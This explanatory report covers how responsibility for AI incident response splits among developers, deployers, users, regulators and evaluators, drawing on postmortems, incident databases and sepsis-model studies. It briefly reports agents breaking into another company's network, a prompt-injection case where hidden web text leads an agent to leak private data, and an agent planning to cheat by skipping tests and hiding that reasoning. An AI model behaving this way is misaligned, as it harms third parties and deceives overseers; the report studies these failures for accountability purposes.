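# Who does what when an AI system fails: developers, deployers, users, regulators, evaluators and assurance bodies in incident response

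## What is an AI incident, and who takes part in the response?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives dangerous advice, wrongly refuses someone a loan or breaks into another company's network, as OpenAI's agents did at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the explanation often involves several companies. One may have trained the model, another built a product on it, and a third offered that product to customers. Incident response means noticing the failure, stopping it, telling the people who need to know, finding the cause and fixing it. In aviation, specialist investigators do much of this work and publish their findings. AI has no such system, as Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights*, and public records of AI failures are based mainly on news reports.

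### Incidents and near misses

A common starting point is the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that writes shared policy standards. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an event an AI incident when an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm, directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm qualify:

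- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition is broad. It includes mental health under health and financial loss under harm to property. It also covers misuse, whether deliberate or not, and harm caused by two systems interacting. An incident can occur before a system is on the market, since training a model on proprietary material may infringe copyright.

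A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not. Perset and Aranda use a separate term, "AI hazard", for near misses and anything else that could plausibly lead to an incident, including ongoing risks that have not yet produced any event.

An invented case shows why the distinction between the two matters. A developer trains a large language model, a system that generates text, and rents out access to it. A software firm builds a customer-service agent on that model and sells it under its own name. An appliance retailer buys the agent and puts it on its website, where it can search help pages, look up orders and issue refunds. On a Friday the retailer publishes a recall notice for an electric heater that can overheat. Over the weekend the developer moves its customers to a new version of the model. On Monday forty of the retailer's customers ask about a warning light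 on the heater, and the agent tells all of them to reset it and keep using it. One of the heaters burns a lodger in a customer's spare room, and the other thirty-nine do no damage.

Under the OECD wording, the burn is an AI incident and the other thirty-nine conversations are near misses. The agent gave the same answer each time, and the outcomes differed only by luck. An organisation that counts only incidents has one case to learn from, and it would have had none if the fortieth customer had been out that evening.

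Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions. They found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from volunteer submissions, includes "near harm" events, while the OECD and the EU's AI Act use "incident" only where harm has happened. Counts from different sources are therefore hard to compare. The definition also affects what companies monitor and, where a law adopts it, what they must report. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries routinely record near misses as part of detection, but no equivalent practice is widely used for AI.

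A reporting system can count near misses without treating them like injuries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the degree to which a risk has materialised as one of seven design choices, along with others such as who submits reports and whether they can stay anonymous. The OECD's reporting form, set out by Perset, Aranda and Rispal in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), has a severity field that runs from hazard to disaster, so the thirty-nine conversations could go on the same form as the burn. The form has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The name and version of the AI system are optional, as are the names of the organisations that developed or deployed it, so a report could have every mandatory field filled in and still leave an investigator unable to tell which model to examine.

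### Who sees what

The heater case involves eight parties. The company that trained the model is the model developer. The software firm is the system provider, the term in EU law for an organisation that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the system in its own business. The forty customers are users, and the lodger, who never spoke to the agent, is an affected person. The other three parties are outside the chain. The regulator here is a product-safety authority. The evaluator is an outside body or researcher that tests AI systems. The assurance body, such as an auditor or certifier, checks a company's systems or procedures against a standard and vouches for the result.

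The developer can put the forty questions to the old and new versions of its model and compare the answers. It may find that the new version relies more heavily on the first document it receives. But the developer does not know about the recall, and the conversations look to it like polite, routine customer service.

The software firm holds the agent's instructions and its activity log, which records the inputs and outputs of the system and its parts, with times and versions. The log shows that the search tool returned an old troubleshooting page ahead of the recall notice, but not which page was right.

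The retailer knows which page was right and has the complaints, but it may not have been told that the model changed over the weekend. In that case, its staff see only that the agent worked on Friday and failed on Monday, and they will probably suspect the recall notice because it is the one thing they changed themselves.

The customers have the conversations and the heaters, but thirty-nine of them have no reason to complain. The lodger knows about the burn but may never learn that an AI system had a part in it. The regulator might receive similar complaints about three other shops and spot a pattern that no single shop could see, but it starts late and relies on what others send. An evaluator could find out how widespread the problem is without access to anyone's logs, by asking other retailers' agents about other recalled products. An assurance body that inspected the retailer in the spring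 knows whether anyone there was responsible for retesting the agent after a model update, but it knows nothing about what happened on Monday.

The failure in this story came from a combination of a new model version, a search tool that ranked an old page first, and a fresh recall notice, so no single party caused it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a business that uses AI may not know the risks that come with it. Suppliers keep knowledge to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. Suppliers may not realise that they have created a risk. And some risks arise only when separately built components are combined, and so stay hidden until the system is in use. The paper is a legal analysis and does not measure how often each of these happens. Two years earlier, the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had reached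 a compatible view from public comments. Its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) calls for developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and for deployers to tell developers about modifications and actual effects.

| Party | Characteristic knowledge | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, test results, known weaknesses, version changes | How customers set up and use the model |
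| System provider | The product's instructions, tools and activity log | Changes inside the model; whether an answer suited the business |
| Deployer | Purpose, local rules, staff practice, complaints | Weaknesses known further up the chain |
| User | The exchange and what came of it | How the system works; whether others had the same problem |
| Affected person | The harm itself | Whether an AI system was involved |
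| Regulator | Reports from many firms; records it can demand | Whatever nobody reports |
| Evaluator | Behaviour under test, across products | Logs and settings of the live system |
| Assurance body | Procedures and controls on the day of the check | Everything that changed afterwards |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. If the retailer had built the agent itself on the rented model, it would have been both provider and deployer. The NTIA notes that a deployer that fine-tunes a model, training it further on its own data, also acts as a developer. Authors also use these terms differently. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm in the middle of the chain and "user" for the business at the end, which EU law calls the deployer. A reader who misses this difference could assign the software firm's duties to the retailer.

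### The stages of response

Response has six stages: detect, contain, report, analyse, correct and share. In the heater case, detection happens when a retailer employee connects the burn with the chat transcript. Containment differs by role. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on security incidents, suggests that organisations running an AI system may need to disable the affected application or coordinate with their suppliers, while AI providers may need to roll a model back to an earlier version, cut off access or restrict what an agent can do. This division also suits accidents. The retailer can take the agent offline within minutes, but only the companies above it in the supply chain can restore Friday's model.

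Reporting means notifying an authority, either because the law requires it or because the retailer chooses to. Analysis is the search for the cause. A full analysis, called a root-cause analysis, traces the failure back to the conditions that would let it recur. Sidhu and colleagues write that analysts need to know how users interacted with the system, what actions an agent took, how its task or permissions changed, who approved design changes, and what safeguards were documented. Much of this information is easy to lose during containment, so someone has to copy the logs before anyone resets the system. Correction in this case might mean ranking recall notices above all other pages and retesting the agent after each model update. Sharing means warning the software firm's other clients, who have the same agent and will eventually publish recall notices too.

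The stages overlap in practice. A report to an authority is often due before the analysis is finished, and the first version may be wrong about the cause.

People tend to use "reporting", "sharing" and "response" loosely, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) tries to pull them apart. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief, dated 12 May 2026, distinguishes them as follows:

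- *Incident response* happens in real time once someone has identified an incident. Its purpose is to contain the damage and recover, and the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead it.
- *Incident reporting* is formal notice to a government authority that a defined kind of event has occurred. It runs in one direction, within a set period, and usually because a law or agreement demands it.
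- *Information sharing* is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. It runs in many directions, does not wait for an event, and depends on trust.

Taking the agent offline is response, notifying the product-safety authority is reporting, and telling other firms that the new model version favours the first document it reads is sharing. The Forum argues for keeping the three separate because each can damage the others. Companies will say less in a sharing forum if what they say there can trigger a duty to report. If a deadline requires companies to report a root cause before they have finished analysing it, their reports will be unreliable. A duty to report does not by itself give anyone the staff or the plans to respond.

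The Forum also argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary sharing, because broad mandatory triggers would overwhelm authorities with reports and discourage early warnings. Its members would have to file many of those reports, so they have an interest in narrow triggers. Its concern about volume is still fair, since an authority would learn little more from forty separate notices about the heater than from one that mentioned all forty conversations. The case is harder when nobody is burned, because there is then no incident to report and the pattern comes to light only if someone discloses it voluntarily. The Forum's own sharing agreement, signed in March 2025, has so far run as a pilot among its member companies, which leaves out firms like the retailer and the software company.

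### How often the roles are separate

In the heater case, the model, the product and the shop belong to three different companies. Many recorded incidents are simpler. Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 linked reports. Each entry has one field for the developer, who produced all or part of the system, and another for the deployer, who was responsible for it in use. They sorted the incidents by whether each field named anyone and whether the names matched. They cleaned the data lightly, for example by counting "unknown-hacker" as unknown.

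Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of incidents. They were the same organisation in almost 45% of all incidents, which leaves a little over a quarter where they were different organisations. Neither was known in 9.4%, and four-fifths of those involved deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. By subtraction, only one of the two was known in about 19% of incidents.

Richards and colleagues also looked separately at victims they call participants, who encounter an AI system while doing something else, such as applying for a job or shopping. Among incidents that harmed this group, the developer was a third party in 25% and impossible to identify in 32%.

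The 45% should also be read with caution, because news coverage favours famous companies and surprising failures, and the database takes almost all its material from English-language media. Large technology companies account for 68% of the incidents in which the developer is also the deployer, and many of these involve social media feeds or Tesla crashes. The developer field also doesn't distinguish the company that trained a model from the company that built a product on it, so the database can't be used to count real incidents involving a company like the software firm in the heater case.

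In a later study, *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,001 incidents from three public sources and had language models identify providers and deployers from the underlying articles, using the EU's definitions. They did not use the databases' own role fields because, they said, those follow other definitions. In one case, the AI Incident Database lists hackers who exploited a Meta chatbot as deployers alongside Meta. Two models coding the same incidents agreed less well on the deployer than on the provider, so deployers seem harder to identify from press coverage. In 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, the coding found neither a provider nor a deployer to name. These alone make up 19% of the whole collection, about double the share of incidents in which Richards and colleagues found neither party known.

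When one company is both developer and deployer, it holds the records of the model and its use, so it could in principle explain the failure alone. But outsiders then have no second account to check it against. Holding all the records also doesn't seem to make companies more forthcoming. Incidents with a single developer-deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Richards and colleagues judged that five of the 163 reports editors had tagged as responses were official, proactive statements by a developer or deployer, and none of the five had enough technical detail for others to learn from. Allmendinger and colleagues found similar reticence in filings to the US securities regulator, where companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents that could be matched to their filings. Richards and colleagues found no response from the model's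 developer when another business had deployed a large technology company's language model, the arrangement closest to the heater case.

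## What can only the developer find out?

In the heater case, only the model developer can look up how it trained the new version, check which server produced each answer, and be certain it still has Friday's model to test. Whether an investigator needs any of this depends on the cause of the failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups and identifies the records that could help confirm or rule out each one. (An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a browser or a payment account.) The approach comes from fields like aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's error.

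### How one cause leads to the next

System factors are problems in how the developer built the system, so they are present wherever the system is used. They can be in the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (instructions the developer places before every conversation) or the scaffolding (the code that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls).

Contextual factors are specific to the situation in which the system failed, such as a vague task, a tool that is broken or has more access than it needs, or a web page that contains false information or hidden commands.

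Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handles the task. Ezell and colleagues sort them by the step at which they occur. An agent can overlook information (observation), misjudge what it means (understanding), choose a bad plan (decision-making) or carry out a good plan badly (action execution). The labels describe behaviour and don't imply that models think as people do.

System factors and contextual factors cause cognitive errors. In the heater case, the new model's reliance on the first document is a system factor, and the search tool's tendency to rank the old page first is a contextual factor. Together they cause an observation error, in which the agent gives too little weight to the recall notice further down.

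Each link suggests a different repair, often by a different company. In a prompt injection attack, for example, hidden text on a web page might trick an agent into sending private data to a stranger. The developer can filter the agent's inputs better, and whoever runs the agent can block the site. Some factors could count as either system or context, and Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose the category that best points to a fix.

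### Which record tests which cause

Many records are relevant to only one link in the chain. The table summarizes how Ezell and colleagues propose matching records to links, what they advise including in a first report, and what they advise the developer or deployer to keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Record | Causes it helps to test | In the first report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
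| System prompt, scaffolding logs | System | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete logs |
| User prompts, web pages and other outside information | Contextual | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete logs |
| Reasoning traces, responses, actions | All three | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete logs, with times and identifiers |
| Technical documentation, change logs | System | Links to public documents | Full documents and a log for each new version |
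| Model version and settings | All three, mainly through replay | Exact version, non-sensitive settings | Access to the same version and runtime |
| Tool information | Contextual | Name, version, what the tool allows | Calls, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

The software firm in the heater case could supply much of this, because it runs the scaffolding and the search tool. But it has no change log for the model, and its activity log may lack the full reasoning trace. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session files that Anthropic's coding agent saves on a user's machine and finding an encrypted signature instead of the reasoning. According to the documentation McCanna cites, Anthropic holds the key, and customers receive a summary unless they have an enterprise agreement.

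The first report is less detailed because logs contain personal data and documentation contains trade secrets. Because of this caution, public advisories about EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, left out the records that would explain why the agent followed the instructions in a malicious email. Sidhu and colleagues also want to limit the first report to what a reporter can reasonably know, with dates and numbers marked as known, estimated or unknown. But their template requires the model's name and version, which the OECD form leaves optional. Without the version, nobody can group reports about the same model or try to replay the incident.

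Reasoning traces look like the most valuable record in the table because they are relevant to every kind of cause. In one test of an OpenAI agent, the trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping the software tests the agent was supposed to pass. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace does not always reflect how the model reached its output. Training can make traces less reliable, because a model that developers penalise for reasoning about cheating may learn to omit that reasoning and still cheat. If the heater agent's trace never mentions the recall notice, an investigator would have reason to suspect an observation error but would still have to test for one.

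### Replaying an incident

The developer can test the explanation with a replay, running the incident again under the same conditions and then changing one condition at a time. For the heater, the developer would give Monday's model the same question and the same two pages, and check that it repeats the bad advice. The developer would then give Friday's model the same input. If Friday's model mentions the recall, the update contributed. To test whether the order of the pages also contributed, the developer would run Monday's model again with the recall notice first. Model outputs are partly random, so each step takes many runs.

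Replaying an incident faithfully requires the complete input, the exact model version, the settings (including the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices), and the scaffolding code and tools as they were at the time. An outsider rarely has all of these. The developer may have withdrawn the old version, and the model's public interface does not include another company's scaffolding or the contents of a customer's shopping cart. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators supervised access, either on the developer's premises or through a special interface that exposes some of the model's internals.

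Even the developer can fail to reproduce a fault in its own system, as Anthropic found in 2025.

### Three faults at once

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse, while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

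The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request went to a wrong server, their later requests tended to go there too.

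The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some got code with obvious errors.

The third came from new code for choosing the next word. Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of this change. The code exposed an old bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable words return completely wrong ones. Engineers had removed a December 2024 workaround that was hiding the bug, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

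Anthropic's tests missed the three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still scores well. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random variation. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not at first connect them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules slowed the work further by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

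The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too as a precaution.

A customer who could reach the same model through Amazon or Google might have noticed that it behaved better there, since the second and third faults did not affect those platforms and the first hardly did. That would have pointed to Anthropic's own servers, but finding the cause took the routing records, the deployment history and the code. Reporting the model version would not have helped, because Claude Sonnet 4 gave both the good and the bad answers. The framework's list of system factors, which Ezell and colleagues call incomplete, covers training, prompts and scaffolding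 but omits the servers and compilers used to run the model.

### Two accounts from 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, again found three overlapping causes, this time in the product built around the model.

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to cut waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April.
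- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model, through the system prompt, to keep its messages short. One test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop in quality, and the instruction came out on 20 April.

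Some of these causes were easier to discover than others. Anthropic had announced the lower default inside the product. Users could also inspect the system prompt, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that a Reddit user found the brevity instructions still in place after their announced removal. The clearing bug, however, got past human and automated code review, and two unrelated experiments at the company masked it when engineers tried to reproduce it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm it. When the company later tested its code-review tool on the faulty change, the newer of two Claude models found the bug, but only when it had access to the surrounding code.

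Outsiders established that the agent's behaviour had changed. Stella Laurenzo, as InfoQ describes, analysed 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching first to editing first. The GitHub user benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted an analysis with the same counts that linked the decline to a February update hiding the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, answered that the update changed only the display, not the reasoning. If so, the users were right that the agent had declined but had misidentified the cause, and they could not have discovered this from their own files because the update had removed the relevant text.

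Cherny's replies also show how a user can help the developer examine its own records. One user sent in feedback codes, which let Cherny read five transcripts and check their settings. The sessions had used high effort throughout, so the lower default had not caused the problem. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. Cherny suggested turning off the feature that lets the model decide how much to reason, and two users who tried this disagreed about whether it helped. Anthropic's account of 23 April doesn't mention this possible fault.

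Outsiders therefore have to rely on the company's word. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Many users suspected that the company was saving computing power. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models on purpose, and its published account fits the symptoms well, but nobody outside the company has the records to check the denial.

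A cause in training can be even harder to see from outside. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff later found that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They then compared outputs from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces answers and the developer's software scores them. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures. The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's own outputs as training examples.

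Users could count the goblins in the model's answers, but they could not see the scores. Even with full access, OpenAI did not find the root cause quickly. It first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time it found the cause. For GPT-4o's excessive flattery in 2025, OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis about the combination of changes responsible. The goblin account was probably easier to publish than one about an injury would be, because the goblins were harmless and funny.

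### How long the evidence lasts

All these investigations used stored records, of which conversations are among the most sensitive. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policy. They recommend a similar pattern, with longer storage for agents that handle money or other risky tasks. A slow investigation can take longer than 30 days. On that schedule, records of the first requests sent to the wrong server, on 5 August 2025, would have expired around 4 September, the day Anthropic deployed the fix.

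Storage periods have since become shorter in some cases and longer in others. By default, Anthropic does not store conversations for businesses that connect to its models directly, except where a feature needs storage, according to its *API and data retention*, as of early December 2026. For its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' storage from 9 June 2026 on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. The longer periods below for flagged conversations and feedback come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, as of June 2026.

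| Material from business customers | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Direct requests to most models | Not stored by default |
| Requests to Covered Models | At least 30 days by default |
| Conversations flagged as policy violations | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for flagged conversations | Up to 7 years |
| Feedback and bug reports, with related data | 5 years |

These periods are better suited to finding misuse than to finding the cause of an accident. The forty heater conversations were polite and broke no policy, so no filter would have flagged them for longer storage. If the lodger's complaint took two months to reach the developer, the developer would probably have deleted the text by then, and the software firm's log would be the only full copy. A bug report filed in the first week could have preserved the evidence for five years.

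Some customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the developer stores no prompts or answers after the model replies. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, since stored conversations can leak or end up in a lawsuit. Even under these contracts, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. An investigator might therefore find a classifier score but not the conversation that produced it.

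Anthropic at first ruled out zero-retention contracts for Covered Models, and business customers objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company reversed this policy in September, after OpenAI adopted zero retention. Eligible customers can now use zero retention for a limited time while Anthropic introduces a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the new arrangement lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that automated systems search the data for serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read the data.

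This is a reasonable answer to the privacy problem, and it changes whom an investigator has to ask. The customer holds the conversations, and the developer holds the model and its change history, so both must cooperate for a replay. A cloud platform can add a third party, as when a business uses a Covered Model through Amazon Bedrock and the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment.

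A short default retention period, with a quick way to extend it for the conversations that matter, is a better compromise than keeping everything for years. It works only if someone raises the alarm before that period ends. Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting less data protects privacy but reduces traceability, and that people can sometimes be identified even in logs stripped of names.

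### What a developer should record, do and hand over

The most useful records for a developer to keep contain little personal data, and keeping them doesn't require storing customers' conversations for longer. Sidhu and colleagues call for a complete, time-stamped history of model updates, further training, safety changes, tool access and deployment approvals, in a form that makes tampering detectable. Anthropic's 2025 faults are a reason to also record routing changes, server settings and compiler versions, and to tag each answer with the configuration that produced it. The goblin case is a reason to keep training scores and the origin of training examples.

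When a credible report arrives, the developer should first suspend deletion of the relevant logs and keep the model version available. It should then compare the timing of complaints with its change history. That comparison might have exposed the traffic change of 29 August sooner. The developer should also test the exact product that customers use. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the public version, after its internal versions behaved differently. Automated monitoring will not replace complaints. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

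Deployers need prompt notice of a new model version or a changed default, with enough detail to retest their own systems. The authority that receives a first report needs the model version, the settings, the tools and a suspected cause marked as provisional. Investigators of a serious incident need the full logs and change history, and a way to run the same model under supervision. The British and American AI safety institutes already have some practice with this kind of access, having tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The developer should also tell investigators which faults it could not reproduce, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.

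## What does the deployer know that the developer does not?

The model's records cannot show the developer in the heater case that the retailer needed the agent to put Friday's recall notice first. The deployer knows such things because it decides how the system works in its own business. In a hospital that uses AI to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, those decisions include the following:

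| Decision | What the hospital knows | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Which patients the system scores, and what staff do with the score | Staff start using it for patients it was never tested on |
| Instructions and settings | The score that triggers an alert | The threshold suits another hospital's patients |
| Tools and permissions | Which records the system can read or change | The system can alter records it only needs to read |
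| Local data | How soon test results reach the record | The system scores patients before their results arrive |
| Staff training | What staff believe the score means | A nurse takes a low score as proof that a patient is safe |
| Checking | Who reads each alert, and how often they dismiss it | Staff see so many false alerts that they ignore a true one |

Ezell and colleagues would class most of these as contextual factors. They can make a model useful at one site and harmful at another, as hospitals found with a widely used sepsis model.

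### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined how well the model worked at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The retrospective study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

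Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

With the alert set at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, and only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. Many of those 843 patients were already getting treatment. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an early warning is meant to help.

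Part of the gap came from different definitions. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher on the team as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic defined the onset of sepsis from billing codes alone. Billing codes can confirm that a patient had sepsis but are a poor guide to when it began. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a model that relies on those orders can look accurate without giving doctors any early warning.

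Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations, from slightly worse than chance to good. Some of that spread probably comes from researchers defining sepsis differently. Even so, a hospital could not tell from Epic's own figures where in the range it would fall.

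Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), this version learns from each hospital's data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported, and the new version performed better than the first at every site.

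Where the model was used still mattered a great deal. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of its cases. The new model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and some hospitals get blood counts faster than others. This affected 30% of the visits with sepsis at Michigan, compared with about 10% at Emory. The accuracy figures exclude these visits.

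False alarms also remain common. At the 60% setting, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients and to plan how staff will handle false alerts. They did not measure whether the alerts save lives. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

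### Who reports a faulty medical device

A hospital that notices a problem like this may have no duty to tell the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* divide the work as follows:

| Event | Manufacturer must tell | Hospital must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Death that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA, within 30 calendar days | FDA and manufacturer, within 10 working days |
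| Serious injury of the same kind | FDA, within 30 calendar days | Manufacturer, within 10 working days (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) |
| Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurs | FDA, within 30 calendar days | Nobody, though it may report voluntarily |
| Event that needs urgent action to protect public health | FDA, within 5 working days | No separate deadline |

Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary of their death and injury reports. The hospital rules do not cover a doctor's own practice.

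An injury report can take about six weeks to reach the FDA, because the hospital has two weeks to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 days to file it. The rule on malfunctions matters more for learning from near misses. Hospital staff are often the first to see a device fail without hurting anyone, but the duty to report falls on the manufacturer, which may never hear about the failure. According to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* (2026), health facilities file only about 0.5% of US device reports. The paper suggests that healthcare providers report so little partly because of unclear reporting routes and lack of awareness.

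*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed in the system between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. No report gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The hospital or patient could have supplied most of the missing details. In some cases the manufacturer had asked for more information and received no answer.

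The categories were often misleading too. Two reports recorded deaths that the reporter did not link to the device. Another recorded an injury after a heart analysis wrongly came back clear, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst rather than the software. Some reports of faulty blood glucose readings turned out to involve user error, such as using an expired test strip.

Many AI failures are not malfunctions in the legal sense. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the model may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. An error shows only across many patients. If the model gives 80% to each of a hundred people and only thirty are ill, it is overestimating the risk, but no single case is a reportable event. Similarly, each case that the first Epic model missed at Michigan could look like bad luck,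 and it took a study of 38,455 hospital stays to show the pattern.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on changes in their training data and in how customers use their devices. This would help, but they concede that a device's patient population can change without the manufacturer's knowledge. The hospital would have to tell the manufacturer about that change. Babic and colleagues also describe how doctors in a busy emergency department may ignore an AI tool that doesn't help, without filing a report, so a useless tool could go unnoticed.

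Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled. The most common problem among the recalled devices was "usage", meaning that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. Of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 12 were recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872. These numbers are small and don't settle how often AI devices cause harm. Manufacturers also file most of the reports and have a reason to blame the user. Unexpected use can also result from poor instructions or a confusing screen. The hospital's training records and its account of how staff worked would help distinguish these causes from user error.

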